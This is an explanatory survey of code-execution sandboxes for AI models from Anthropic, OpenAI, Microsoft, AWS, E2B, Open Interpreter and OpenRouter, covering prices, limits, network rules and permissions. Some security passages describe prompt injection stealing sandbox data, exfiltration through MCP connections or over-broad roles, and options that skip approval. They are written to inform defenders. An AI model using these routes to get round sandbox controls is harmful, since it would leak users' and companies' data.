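The companies also charge differently. OpenAI's Assistants API charged $0.03 per session, however many times the code ran. If each run counts as one call, ten runs in a conversation would cost $0.30 at Mistral's launch price and $0.05 at xAI, while Google would charge only for the tokens. Code Interpreter got its best results on MATH by working in short steps and checking its answers. Charging by the run makes this more expensive, though the cost would rarely matter at xAI's half a cent per run.

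None of the three companies documents a way to install packages in its basic tool. Google and Mistral allow it in separate sandboxes for agents, where code can also have network access and files last longer. xAI has moved in the same direction with Grok Bot, which it released in August 2026 and describes as working on a "persistent cloud computer".

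## Code execution in Claude

OpenAI, Google, Mistral and xAI all run the model's code on servers, but Anthropic first ran it in the user's browser. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic introduces a new feature that lets it write data analysis* (2024) reported that on 24 October 2024 Anthropic gave its chatbot, Claude, an analysis tool that wrote and ran JavaScript. In May 2025 Anthropic released a tool for developers that ran Python in a hosted container, and in September it gave the Claude app a hosted container too.

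### JavaScript in the browser

JavaScript is the language behind the interactive parts of web pages. Every browser has an interpreter for it and keeps a page's code away from the computer's files and other programs. By running code in the browser, Anthropic could offer code execution without paying for a container for each conversation, although it did not give this as a reason.

Anthropic's *Introducing the analysis tool in Claude.ai* describes a "built-in code sandbox" in which Claude could do complex maths, work through an uploaded table and try out ideas before answering. The tool was a preview that any user could switch on. One of Anthropic's examples was a finance team turning its figures into a dashboard. Anthropic promised more accurate answers but published no test results.

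The main drawback was probably the language, since most popular data analysis packages, such as pandas, are written for Python. In November 2025 Anthropic added a note that it was replacing the tool with code execution in a container, which could run the same analyses and also produce downloadable spreadsheets and reports.

### Python in a container

Anthropic launched the API's code execution tool as a beta on 22 May 2025, the same day as the models Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*. The tool ran only Python, in a Linux container that had 1 GiB of memory and no network access and lasted one hour. Anthropic's first documentation lists 16 preinstalled libraries, including pandas, Matplotlib and SymPy. Developers could use a separate Files API to upload data and download any charts that Claude's programs drew.

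That documentation includes a sample response to a request for the mean and standard deviation of the numbers from 1 to 10. Claude's program used NumPy, which calculates the population standard deviation by default, and Claude reported that result without mentioning the sample formula. The response includes the program, so a developer who knows NumPy could work out which formula Claude used.

### File creation in the Claude app

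On 9 September 2025, Anthropic's *Claude can now create and edit files* (2025) announced that Claude could produce Excel spreadsheets, Word documents, PowerPoint slides and PDFs by writing and running code in a "private computer environment". Max, Team and Enterprise subscribers could try the feature first by switching on a setting called "Upgraded file creation and analysis".

Willison thought the name was terrible and the release confusing, because Claude already had the analysis tool. He explained that the new feature worked entirely differently and was much closer to Code Interpreter. It gave Claude a container on a server, where Claude could run shell commands and programs in Python and Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a browser.

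The shell commands were the biggest difference from OpenAI's 2023 design. Bash, the usual command language on Linux, can start a program in any installed language, search a folder, unpack an archive or install a package. To turn a PDF report into slides, for instance, Claude might extract the text with one command, write a Python program that builds the slides, and check the finished file with another command. OpenAI later added Bash to ChatGPT.

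Anthropic made file creation generally available on paid plans on 21 October 2025, and by November 2026 free users had it too. Each file can be up to 30 MB, less than a third of the limit that ChatGPT users reported in 2023.

### One company, several network rules

When Anthropic launched file creation, it warned that the feature gave Claude internet access, which "may put your data at risk". The API tool had no internet access at launch and still has none. Code run in the API tool can use only the preinstalled libraries, while code in the app's container can install others from approved sources.

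Anthropic's *Create and edit files with Claude*, the help page for the app, gives these settings as of November 2026:

| Product or plan | Network access by default | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| API code execution tool | None | Nobody |
| App: Free, Pro, Max and Ultra | Approved package sources | The user |
| App: Team | Off, or package sources only | The organization's owners |
| App: Enterprise (new organizations) | Off | The organization's owners |

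The entry for the Team plan is uncertain because the help page contradicts itself. One passage lists the default as no network access, and another as access to package managers, which fetch and install packages. Team account owners may want to check the setting themselves.

The approved sources include GitHub, the main registries for Python, JavaScript and Rust packages, the servers for Ubuntu Linux, and two of Anthropic's own addresses. Owners of Team and Enterprise accounts can add domains to this allowlist, or let Claude contact any domain not on Anthropic's legal blocklist. Anthropic calls the second option the riskiest. It recommends that cautious organizations start with the network off, then allow package managers, and add particular domains only as they need them.

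Anthropic says it disabled network access in the API container for security, but it does not explain why the app's rules are looser. One plausible reason is that developers can write other tools to fetch data or run code elsewhere, whereas app users have only the container Anthropic provides.

Anthropic acknowledges on its help page that prompt injection could be used to steal data from the app's sandbox. A 2025 disclosure about Claude's file interface concerned this kind of leak. Anthropic uses a classifier to look for prompt injections and stops the code if it detects one. It also asks users to watch what Claude does and stop it if it uses data unexpectedly, which seems a lot to expect of someone who cannot read the code.

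Anthropic says that turning the network off removes this risk entirely. But it says on the same page that Claude can still communicate through any Model Context Protocol (MCP) connections, whatever the network setting. MCP is a standard way to connect models to outside tools and data. If an organization turns off the sandbox's network but connects Claude to a service that can send messages, data could still leave through that service.

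Claude Managed Agents, a service for longer tasks that Anthropic launched in beta in April 2026, has its own network rules. Developers can give an agent's sandbox unrestricted network access or limit it to a list of hosts. At first this list applied only to code in the sandbox, but since 7 October 2026 it has also applied to the agent's separate tools for searching the web and fetching pages. On the same day, Anthropic restricted the fetching tool to addresses that had already appeared in a user's message, a search result or a previously fetched page, to reduce the risk of data exfiltration.

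### Versions of the API tool

Each version of the API tool has a date in its name, but this is not always the release date. The original, `code_execution_20250522`, ran only Python. Anthropic released its replacement, `code_execution_20250825`, on 2 September 2025, a week before it announced file creation in the app. This version can run Bash commands and view, create and edit files. Claude still writes most of its programs in Python, but it now saves a program as a file and runs it with a command. It can also write programs in other languages.

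The next version, `code_execution_20260120`, added interpreter variables that persist between requests and programmatic tool calling, which lets code that Claude writes use the developer's other tools. Anthropic had introduced programmatic tool calling as a beta in November 2025, and took both it and the code execution tool out of beta on 17 February 2026. The release notes have no January entry for the new version, and Anthropic's developer libraries added support for it only in June.

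The latest version, `code_execution_20260521`, came out on 11 June 2026. It runs the same software and changes only the tool description that Claude receives. The description now includes the 90-second limit on each block of Python run with programmatic tool calling, so Claude can split a long calculation into shorter blocks instead of discovering the limit when its program stops.

Anthropic has also expanded the list of preinstalled libraries from 16 to 28, and 11 of the 12 additions read or write Office files or PDFs. In October 2025 it introduced Agent Skills, folders of instructions and scripts that Claude loads for a particular kind of task. Anthropic's ready-made skills cover PowerPoint, Excel, Word and PDF files, and they require the code execution tool. Developers can therefore use Claude to produce much the same documents as the app does, even though the API container cannot download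 anything.

### Reusing a container

The API starts a new container for each request unless the developer includes the ID of an existing one. Every response from the tool contains the ID of the container it used. In an example from Anthropic, the first request has Claude save a random number in a file, and the second has it read the number and calculate its square. If the second request left out the ID, it would run in a new container without the file.

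Anthropic saves a checkpoint of the container after about five minutes without activity. A later request with the container's ID restores it if the container is less than 30 days old. After 30 days, the API returns an error and the developer has to start a new container. In the original version of the tool, the limit was one hour. Each response also includes an expiry time, but this is a shorter, rolling value, so a developer who relied on it might abandon a container that was still available.

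Files persist in a reused container with every version of the tool, but variables persist only with `code_execution_20260120` or later, and only when the developer uses programmatic tool calling. Otherwise, Claude runs each Python program with a separate Bash command and the program's variables are lost when it ends, so Claude has to save anything it will need later to a file. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, accepts the newer versions, but variables do not persist with any of them.

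Developers can easily lose files by accident. The API sometimes pauses a long task until the developer sends the response back. If the developer forgets to include the container's ID, Claude continues in a new container, without the files it had already made. Anthropic also warns that if a developer gives Claude a second place to run code, such as a command-line tool on the developer's own machine, Claude may use the wrong one or expect files from one to be in the other. Anthropic suggests explaining the difference in the instructions.

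Because containers persist for a long time, Anthropic retains uploaded files, outputs and other container contents for up to 30 days. The tool is therefore not eligible for the zero data retention arrangements that Anthropic offers some customers.

### Limits and price

As of November 2026, each API container has 5 GiB of memory, up from 1 GiB in the first version. It still has 5 GiB of disk space and one processor. Anthropic does not publish the maximum time for a tool call.

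Anthropic charges $0.05 per hour for each container, with a five-minute minimum, after 1,550 free hours per organization each month. In May 2025 the free allowance was 50 hours a day, according to WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Boosts Claude 4 AI Agents with New Developer Toolkit* (2025). That is also 1,550 hours over a 31-day month, but a monthly allowance suits developers whose use varies from day to day.

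Five minutes of container time costs about $0.004, however many programs Claude runs. A thousand conversations that each used a container for five minutes would take about 83 hours and cost $4.17, or nothing if the organization had enough free hours left. OpenAI's Assistants API would have charged $30 for a thousand sessions. If a developer includes a file, Anthropic charges for the container even if Claude runs no code, because the file has already been loaded.

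Since February 2026, code execution has been free in any request that includes the current web search or web fetch tool. The developer pays for tokens but not for the container, even if some of the code is unrelated to the search.

### Calling tools from code

When Anthropic launched programmatic tool calling in November 2025, its engineers pointed out that each conventional tool call needs another run of the model and adds its results to the context window, whether or not they are useful.

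Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* describes the alternative, in which Claude writes a program that calls the tools itself. The developer has to mark the tools that programs may use. Suppose a manager wants to know which of 20 employees exceeded their travel budgets last quarter, and the developer has provided tools that look up employees, expenses and budgets. In simplified form, Claude's program might look like this:

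```python
over_budget = []
for person in get_team("sales"):
    expenses = get_expenses(person["id"], "Q3")
    spent = sum(item["amount"] for item in expenses)
    limit = get_budget(person["id"])
    if spent > limit:
        over_budget.append((person["name"], spent, limit))
print(over_budget)
```

When the program reaches `get_expenses`, the developer's software looks up the expenses and returns them to the program. This lets the program use outside data even though the container has no internet access. If each employee has 50 to 100 expenses, the program may process as many as 2,000 items, but Claude receives only the names and totals that the last line prints. In the usual loop, Claude would have to read all the items and add them up itself.

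According to *Advanced tool use*, a summary of Anthropic's November 2025 post, the method cut average token use on complex tasks by 37%, from 43,588 to 27,297. Accuracy rose from 25.6% to 28.5% on a knowledge retrieval test and from 46.5% to 51.2% on a set of more general tasks. These accuracy gains are modest, so the savings in tokens and time are a stronger reason to use the method.

The method also prevents Claude from noticing problems in data it never receives. If one employee's expenses were in yen and the rest in dollars, the program above would add them up without raising an error and wrongly report that the employee was over budget. Claude might have noticed the different currency if it had read the items.

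Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* applies the same idea to tool descriptions. An agent with many MCP connections may have to load hundreds of them before it starts work. Anthropic suggests presenting each tool as a small code file, so the agent can look through the folders and read only the files it needs. A program the agent writes can then, for example, fetch a document from Google Drive and copy it into a Salesforce customer record without passing the whole document through the model.

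### Filtering web results

On 17 February 2026 Anthropic added code execution to its web search and web fetch tools. Previously, Claude had to load search results and entire web pages into its context window, although much of that text was irrelevant. With the new versions, Claude can write a program that removes irrelevant text before it enters the context window, which Anthropic calls dynamic filtering. The API provides the sandbox automatically, so developers do not need to add the code execution tool themselves. Willison (2026) took the release as further evidence that code execution was the best general tool for helping language models work with data.

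Anthropic's *Increase web search accuracy and efficiency with dynamic filtering* (2026) reports a test of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 with and without filtering. The models had no tools other than web search. The test used two benchmarks: BrowseComp, which asks for a single fact that is deliberately hard to find online, and DeepsearchQA, which asks the model to find every correct answer to questions that have many.

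| Benchmark and model | Without filtering | With filtering |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp, Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3% | 46.6% |
| BrowseComp, Opus 4.6 | 45.3% | 61.6% |
| DeepsearchQA, Sonnet 4.6 | 52.6% | 59.4% |
| DeepsearchQA, Opus 4.6 | 69.8% | 77.3% |

The BrowseComp scores are the share of correct answers. The DeepsearchQA scores are F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of the model's answers that are correct) and recall (the share of the correct answers that the model found):

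F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a question has ten correct answers and a model gives eight answers, six of them correct, its precision is 75%, its recall is 60%, and its F1 score is about 67%. A model can't get a high F1 score just by listing everything it finds or by giving only the one answer it is sure of.

Anthropic reports an average improvement of 11% with 24% fewer input tokens. The 11% is evidently in percentage points, since the four gains in the table average 11 points. The relative gains range from about 11% for Opus on DeepsearchQA to 40% for Sonnet on BrowseComp.

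Anthropic tested each model on the same benchmarks with and without filtering, so the comparison is good evidence that filtering helped these two models with difficult searches. All four scores rose, and the gains were larger than those from programmatic tool calling in the earlier tests. However, Anthropic was testing its own product and did not report how much the scores varied between runs. Both benchmarks involve long searches through many pages, where discarding irrelevant text should help most. Filtering would probably help much less with a simple question that one search result can answer.

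Anthropic also quotes Quora, which runs the chatbot platform Poe. Quora reported that Opus 4.6 with filtering was more accurate than other leading models in its internal tests. Because Quora compared different models, its result does not show how much of the advantage came from filtering.

When Anthropic weighted tokens by price, filtering lowered the total for Sonnet on both benchmarks but raised it for Opus. The code that Claude writes counts as output, which costs more than input. Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. At those prices, a filter that removes 10,000 tokens of web text saves nothing if Claude has to write 2,000 extra tokens of code to do it. Anthropic advises developers to measure the cost on their own typical searches.

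## Code interpreters as a cloud service at Microsoft and Amazon

The cloud platforms Microsoft Azure and Amazon Web Services (AWS) sell sandboxes that work with any model. The customer's software sends code to the sandbox and collects the output. The customer also decides whether the code can connect to the internet and which company data it can read. Anthropic's code execution tool, by contrast, works only with Claude, and Anthropic sets its network rules.

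Customers take on part of the security work. Microsoft and Amazon have to isolate each customer's code from their own systems and from other customers, but this isolation will not protect a database if the customer gives the sandbox the database password and internet access.

### Azure dynamic sessions

Microsoft began a public preview of dynamic sessions, part of its Azure Container Apps service, on 21 May 2024 (Microsoft, *Public preview*, 2024). The built-in interpreter ran Python at first. Chu (2024), in *Azure Container Apps dynamic sessions general availability, and more*, announced the full release that November, along with a preview of JavaScript, and said the service powered Microsoft Copilot, the company's AI assistant. A 2025 security report examined Copilot's code sandbox.

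Microsoft's *Serverless code interpreter sessions in Azure Container Apps* explains that Hyper-V, the company's virtual machine software, isolates each session. This isolation is stronger than that of an ordinary container, and Microsoft recommends the service for code that may be malicious, including code from language models.

A customer first creates a session pool, a group of sessions with the same settings. Azure keeps unused sessions ready, so a new one is available in less than a second. The customer's software sends each piece of code with a session identifier, which is text the customer chooses. Azure runs the code in the session with that identifier, or starts a new session if none is running.

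Suppose a company's chatbot uses the conversation number as the identifier. A user in conversation 1041 uploads a sales table, and every later request with that number can use the same file. Conversation 1042 gets a separate session. Azure has no information about which person is behind each number, so if a bug in the chatbot attaches the wrong number to a request, one user's code will run in a session that contains another user's files. Microsoft warns customers that their applications must prevent this. In ChatGPT, OpenAI matches users to sessions itself.

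Microsoft's *Use session pools in Azure Container Apps* lists the main settings. A pool can have up to 600 sessions at once. Azure deletes a session after an idle period, which the customer can set from five minutes to an hour. Every request restarts the idle period, so a session in regular use can last much longer. Code can run for up to 220 seconds at a time, compared with 30 seconds in Google's basic tool. Each uploaded file can be up to 128 MB.

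Network access for a pool is off by default. Turning it on gives the code access to the whole internet, because there is no allowlist. A customer whose programs need exchange rates from one website must therefore allow access to every site, or have its own software fetch the rates and upload them. Microsoft warns that untrusted code with internet access could attack other machines, and tells customers to assume that the code is malicious and can read everything in the container, including any passwords.

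The built-in interpreter does not write to Azure's logging service, so customers who want a record of what the code did have to keep it themselves. In March 2026 Microsoft added a built-in MCP endpoint, which made the sessions easier for agents to use (Kalis, 2026).

A newer service, Azure Container Apps Sandboxes, gives customers more control. They can allow or deny particular domains, and they can suspend a sandbox and later resume it with its memory and files intact. That would preserve a program's variables over a weekend, whereas a dynamic session would lose them after at most an hour of inactivity. Microsoft's *Dynamic Sessions and Sandboxes* listed Sandboxes as still in preview in September 2026.

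### OpenAI's shell on Azure

Microsoft also resells OpenAI's models and some of the tools they use through Azure, including the shell tool, which lets a model run commands in a hosted Linux container. OpenAI's version and Azure's have the same operating system, Python version and folder for finished files, and nearly the same request format. The main documented difference is in network access.

OpenAI's containers have no outbound network access by default. To enable it, according to OpenAI's *Shell*, an administrator sets an allowlist for the organization, and a developer then names the domains that a request needs. In OpenAI's example, the model installs two Python packages from PyPI, fetches release pages from GitHub and writes a summary.

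A customer tried this example on Azure in March 2026. *Unable to use openai responses api shell tool with network access* (GS, 2026), a post on Microsoft's forum, reports that Azure rejected it with an error stating that "the organization policy disables container network access". An AI-generated reply advised the customer to ask an administrator to change the policy, and a Microsoft moderator gave similar advice in April. The moderator thought the block came from Azure Policy, a service that companies use to enforce their own rules, and wrote that the request would work once the customer's administrator lifted it. But the moderator only suggested what such a policy might be called, and nobody in the thread confirmed that the advice worked.

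Microsoft's own documentation contradicts the forum replies. As of June 2026, *Use the shell tool with the Azure OpenAI Responses API* stated that "Hosted containers don't have outbound network access" and gave no way to turn it on. If that is right, Microsoft imposes the block and a customer's administrator cannot remove it. The documentation is more credible because it is newer and the moderator does not seem to have tried the fix.

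The block on network access probably still holds in December 2026. Microsoft announced outbound network controls in September, but they are for hosted agents, a separate product from the shell tool. *Control where your hosted agent connects with network egress* (Imam, 2026) describes these controls, which include an audit mode that lets customers observe an agent's connections before they enforce any rules. Azure's support for OpenAI's tools has changed quickly, however. In November 2025, a moderator explained in another forum thread, *Azure OpenAI Code Interpreter* (2025), that customers could not fully manage Code Interpreter's containers from Python. By June 2026, Microsoft's documentation included Python code for creating a container. A customer who needs network access could send a test request to check whether the block still applies.

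A developer who moves an application from OpenAI to Azure may not notice the difference until a program tries to download something and fails. The application can instead fetch the data itself and pass it to the model, or the developer can use the tool's local mode, in which the model still writes the commands but the developer runs them on their own machines. In local mode, the developer can set any network rules but is also responsible for isolation.

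Azure ends a session after 20 idle minutes and deletes the container an hour after creating it. A user whose analysis takes all afternoon would have to move files through several containers. Anthropic keeps a container available for 30 days.

### Amazon's AgentCore Code Interpreter

AWS introduced its equivalent on 1 August 2025, according to AWS News' *Introducing the Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter* (2025). It is part of AgentCore, a set of services for building and running agents, which also supports models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Like Mistral, AWS uses OpenAI's name for the tool.

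The sandbox runs Python, JavaScript and TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript. According to AWS's *Execute code and analyze data using Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter*, code can run for up to 15 minutes by default, and customers can extend this to eight hours. They can send files of up to 100 MB directly, or up to 5 GB through S3, Amazon's file storage service, which makes the sandbox better suited to very large datasets than Azure's dynamic sessions.

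AWS provides a ready-made interpreter with the most restrictive settings. Customers who want different settings create their own interpreter and choose its network mode and permissions. AWS's *Resource management* describes three network modes.

In **Sandbox mode**, code has limited access to AWS services such as S3. Serverless, which makes software for deploying applications to AWS, says this mode has no public internet access. A program could load a sales table from a company's S3 storage, for instance, but not look up exchange rates on a website. Despite its name, the mode does not isolate code completely. AWS changed its documentation to specify "limited" access after a security disclosure in March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms*.

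In **Public mode**, code can connect to the internet, so it can download packages, read websites, use other companies' services and send data to them.

**VPC mode** connects the sandbox to a virtual private cloud, a private network that a customer sets up inside AWS. Companies often keep databases and internal services on such a network so that outsiders cannot connect to them. AWS gives the sandbox a private address on the network, like the company's other machines. AWS added this option on 25 September 2025, according to its *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime, Browser, and Code Interpreter add support for VPC* (2025).

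The customer controls connections within the network with security groups, which are sets of firewall rules. For the code to query a MySQL database, for example, the sandbox's security group must allow outgoing connections to the database on port 3306, MySQL's default, and the database's group must allow incoming connections from the sandbox. If those are the only rules, the code can query that database but cannot connect to a payroll server on the same network.

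A sandbox in VPC mode has no internet access by default. AWS's *Configure Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime and tools for VPC* explains that customers can add it with a NAT gateway, which lets machines with only private addresses connect to the internet. AWS's setup steps for the code interpreter recommend using parts of the network that have such a gateway. A customer who chose VPC mode to prevent data exfiltration would be better off without a gateway, or with strict rules on what can pass through it.

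AWS also offers an automated compliance check, *bedrockagentcore-codeinterpreter-networkmode-check*, which flags custom interpreters in Public or Sandbox mode. Because it tests only the mode, an interpreter on a private network with unrestricted internet access would pass. Since January 2026, companies have also been able to require their developers to use approved parts of the network and approved security groups, according to AWS's *Release notes for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*.

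According to AWS, customers who define the interpreter in CloudFormation, its system for setting up resources from a template, must replace the interpreter to change the mode.

### Permissions and company data

A network connection to S3 does not by itself let a program read the files there. AWS also checks whether the program has permission. AWS's *Creating an AgentCore Code Interpreter* tells customers to give the interpreter a role, which is a set of permissions that its code can use. A rule in a role might look like this:

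```json
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Action": "s3:GetObject",
  "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::example-sales/*"
}
```

The customer's rule lets the code read any file in an S3 storage folder, or bucket, named `example-sales`. AWS denies any request that no rule allows. If the model writes a program that asks for a file in `example-payroll`, the request fails, whether the cause was a user's mistake or a prompt injection. If the rule covered every bucket, the same program could read the payroll file, even in sandbox mode, because code in that mode can use S3.

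The role belongs to the interpreter, not to the person asking the question. Suppose a company builds one assistant for its sales and payroll departments and gives the interpreter access to both departments' storage buckets. A salesperson who cannot open the payroll files directly might still get their contents from the assistant, unless the company's software checks each request. It would be safer to give each department its own interpreter with a separate role.

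Customers can easily grant too much access. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the default role in AWS's starter toolkit can include read access to every S3 bucket in the account and full access to both the account's stored secrets and DynamoDB, an AWS database service. Few data analysis tasks need all of that. Narrow permissions also limit the damage from other security failures, such as the flaws in AWS's developer kit that Mascellino (2026) reported in September in *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials*.

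According to InfoQ (2026), customers can similarly give Azure's newer Sandboxes a managed identity, an account that lets a sandbox use other Azure services without a stored password. Customers still have to decide what the identity can access.

### Packages and customization

| Service | Preinstalled | Ways to add packages |
|---|---|---|
| Azure dynamic sessions | Popular Python packages, including pandas and scikit-learn | Internet access, or a custom container |
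| OpenAI's hosted shell on Azure | Python 3.11 | Files supplied by the customer |
| AgentCore Code Interpreter | About 240 Python packages and five for Node.js | Downloads, if the network mode allows them |

AWS's *Pre-installed libraries* lists PyTorch, several packages for PDFs and Office files, and `boto3`, a Python library for working with S3 and other AWS services. Models can also install packages during a session. LlamaIndex's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter Tools* offers this feature to developers who build agents with LlamaIndex. Packages can come straight from the internet in Public mode, but in VPC mode the customer has to add an internet connection or keep a copy of the packages on its private network.

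AWS customers can also install their own security certificates so that code can connect to internal services that use them. Microsoft lets customers add skills like Anthropic's to Azure's version of the shell tool.

Azure's dynamic sessions allow the most customization. In Microsoft's *Azure Container Apps custom container sessions*, the customer supplies a container image, a packaged copy of all the software that a session needs. The image can contain any programming language and packages, and Azure uses it to start every session in the pool. Customers can also choose the memory and processing power, and send the program's output to Azure's logging service.

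A custom image lets a company use unusual packages while keeping the network off, which neither of Azure's built-in options makes easy. The company could test and approve a particular version of each package, and no program could replace it with a newer one from the internet. But the company has to write a small web server that receives and runs the code. Azure also keeps a stored copy of the image, so the company has to build a new image and point the pool to it whenever it adds or updates a package.

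## Open-source projects and independent sandbox companies

Developers outside OpenAI had built their own versions of Code Interpreter well before Azure and AWS sold one. By early September 2023, two months after OpenAI released the tool to all Plus subscribers, people could use Open Interpreter, a free program, to run a model's code on their own computers. They could also test a plugin from the company E2B that ran the code on a hosted Linux machine. Both allowed internet access, which OpenAI had blocked. PyPI's *Code Interpreter API* describes another unofficial copy, based on LangChain, a toolkit for building software with language models. This copy also allowed internet access and automatically installed missing Python packages.

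### Open Interpreter

Open Interpreter launched on 3 September 2023, according to its Product Hunt page (*Open Interpreter*, 2023). The program runs in a terminal. It gives the model a single function, which takes the name of a programming language and some code, and runs the code directly on the user's computer. Early users could choose GPT-4, GPT-3.5 or Code Llama, a model they could run on their own machines.

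Open Interpreter's early documentation listed OpenAI's restrictions on network access, packages, uploads and sessions, and its 120-second limit on running time. A program running on the user's own computer had none of these restrictions.

One of the developers' examples was a request to add subtitles to every video in a folder. A ChatGPT user would have had to upload the videos, keep each under 100 MB, and download the results before the session expired. Open Interpreter could use the videos already on the user's disk and save the new files there. It could also install whatever software it needed and run for as long as the task took.

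Open Interpreter ran code on the user's own computer, without the isolation ChatGPT provided. A faulty program in ChatGPT could ruin the uploaded copy of a spreadsheet, but in Open Interpreter it could delete the original. The developers warned of data loss, changes to system settings and security risks. The code could also read files unrelated to the task and send them over the internet.

Open Interpreter's main protection was to show the user each piece of code and ask for approval before running it. This only works if the user reads the code and knows enough programming to judge it. Users could also skip the approval step with the `-y` option. The developers told anyone who did so to watch the program "like a self-driving car" and be ready to close the terminal, or to run it in a more isolated environment such as Google Colab, a hosted service for running Python.

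In *open-interpreter*, Willison (2024) describes asking the program in November 2024 to find the largest files on his desktop. It wrote some Python, asked permission to run it, and then listed five files. He noted that a lot could go wrong if a user pressed "y" without carefully reviewing the code. The developers were working on a safe mode that scanned code for dangerous patterns. Willison was not convinced by it and thought a sandbox would be much more robust, but said sandboxing Python was still very difficult.

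In his test, the code ran locally but the model, GPT-4o, ran on OpenAI's servers, so the names and sizes of his files went to OpenAI as part of the program's output. Keeping them on his computer would have required a local model such as Code Llama.

Open Interpreter offered two optional kinds of isolation. Users could run everything in a Docker container, which was experimental, or send code to E2B's servers. The E2B option covered only Python, so shell commands and JavaScript still ran on the user's computer. If someone using E2B asked Open Interpreter to tidy a folder, a shell command could easily have rearranged the real folder.

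According to Pozo Ramos's *Open Interpreter*, last updated in November 2026, the program is now a modified copy of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which shares its name with the 2021 model. It runs commands in a built-in sandbox on macOS, Linux and Windows. The user can restrict it to reading files, let it write in the project's folder, or give it full access. A separate setting controls when it asks for approval. The `--yolo` option removes both the sandbox and the approval step, and is meant only for disposable machines.

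### E2B

E2B kept the code on a server but removed the other restrictions. On 1 August 2023, Tizkova invited people to test E2B's ChatGPT plugin, which gave the model a Linux machine with a terminal, a file system and internet access. The plugin initially supported nine languages, including Python, Java, Rust and PHP. ChatGPT still wrote the code, but E2B ran it. A destructive program could wreck the rented machine without harming the user's computer, but the user had to upload any files the program needed.

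E2B now sells sandboxes that developers can use with any model. Code in a sandbox can contact any machine on the internet unless the developer turns this off or sets an allowlist, according to E2B's *Internet access*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft chose the opposite default for their developer tools. E2B does not give a reason, but its customers often need to install packages or download source code, and many of them would have to unblock the network before doing anything else.

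E2B's allowlist can filter by domain name only for ordinary web traffic, so developers have to use IP addresses for everything else. When a developer lists a domain, E2B also permits all traffic to one of Google's public name servers, which programs use to look up addresses, unless the developer chooses another server or none. E2B warns that many websites share servers, so allowing one site can allow others.

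Blocked connections can also mislead a model. E2B's firewall accepts a connection before determining whether to let any data through. A program that checks only whether the connection opened will wrongly report that the site is reachable, and the model may then look for the fault in its own code. E2B advises developers to check for a reply instead.

E2B also provides a sandbox with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, already installed. Developers can let the agent run every command without approval, because its mistakes cannot affect their computers. This is safer than Open Interpreter's `-y`, but the open network still leaves anything inside the sandbox exposed. E2B therefore recommends restricting network access when an agent handles secrets or untrusted material.

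E2B has a beta feature that adds passwords and access tokens to outgoing requests at a proxy outside the sandbox, as Google does for its agents. Cloudflare built the same protection into its sandboxes.

### Pausing and restoring a machine

Many hosted tools keep files between runs but lose everything in memory. When a developer pauses an E2B sandbox, E2B saves both its disk and its memory, including variables and running programs. When the sandbox resumes, the programs continue from where they stopped, and new code can use the saved variables.

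Memory takes time to save. E2B needs about four seconds per GiB to pause a machine, so one with 8 GiB takes about half a minute. Developers who do not need the memory can choose a smaller snapshot of the disk alone, as E2B's *Filesystem-only snapshots* describes:

| | Disk and memory | Disk only |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Kept | Kept |
| Variables and running programs | Kept | Lost |
| Connections to outside clients | Dropped | Dropped |
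| Time to resume | About one second | Several seconds, for a reboot |

E2B runs a small program of its own inside each sandbox, and a sandbox restored from memory keeps the old version of that program indefinitely. Developers can update it by saving only the disk when they pause the sandbox, then rebooting.

E2B deletes a sandbox when its time runs out unless the developer has set it to pause instead. A paused sandbox stays in storage until the developer deletes it, so a company that pauses one per user and never deletes any will accumulate its users' files and the contents of memory. A sandbox can run for up to 24 hours on the paid Pro plan and one hour on the basic plan, but pausing and resuming it resets the time limit.

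Developers can also start several new sandboxes from one snapshot. For example, once an agent has installed a project's software, a developer could make three copies of the sandbox and have the agent try a different fix in each.

Manus, a company whose agent carries out long tasks, gives each task a virtual machine that sleeps when idle and wakes with its files unchanged. Manus may delete the machine after 7 days of continuous sleep for free users, or 21 for Pro subscribers. If the user returns after that, Manus creates a new machine and restores the uploaded files and finished products, but not temporary files or intermediate code. Someone who came back after a month to change a chart would find the chart, but the agent might have to rewrite the program that drew it.

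The hosting company Fly.io has gone further and made persistent machines, called Sprites, its standard product for agents. Sprites keep their contents between uses, and customers can save checkpoints. Willison quotes Kurt Mackey of Fly.io, who argues that "ephemeral sandboxes are obsolete" because a coding agent that gets a new machine for every job has to rebuild its working environment each time. Fly.io had sold disposable sandboxes for years and now had a replacement to sell, but Mackey is right about the wasted work. Disposable machines are still useful because deleting one also deletes anything harmful that a program left on it, while on a persistent machine someone has to notice the problem and restore an earlier checkpoint.

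### OpenRouter's shell tool

OpenRouter gives developers access to many companies' models through one API. In 2026 it added a shell tool, still in beta, that it calls a "clone of OpenAI's hosted shell tool that works with any model". In an example from OpenRouter's *Give any model a terminal and files*, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek checks which version of Python is installed, then writes and runs a program that prints the first 20 prime numbers.

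Developers can send the request in OpenAI's format. If they choose an OpenAI model, OpenRouter passes the request to OpenAI's shell. For any other model, OpenRouter runs the commands in its own sandbox and returns the results in the same format. A developer can therefore switch from an OpenAI model to DeepSeek's by changing the model's name, without editing the code that handles the tool. The switch also moves the user's files to a different company's sandbox, which the developer might not notice.

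OpenRouter also supports Anthropic's format through a separate Bash tool. By default, the tool returns commands for the developer's application to run, but the developer can choose to run them in OpenRouter's sandbox instead.

Unlike E2B, OpenRouter blocks internet access by default. A developer can set an allowlist when the container starts but cannot change it while the container is running. If the list includes `pypi.org` but not `files.pythonhosted.org`, Python's package installer, pip, fails because it needs both. The model receives the connection error and can respond to it, but it cannot change the list.

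Each command runs separately, as Claude's Bash commands do, and can take up to five minutes. A container sleeps after five idle minutes. OpenRouter keeps the files in the container's home directory for 30 days after the last use, then deletes them, but does not save temporary files elsewhere.

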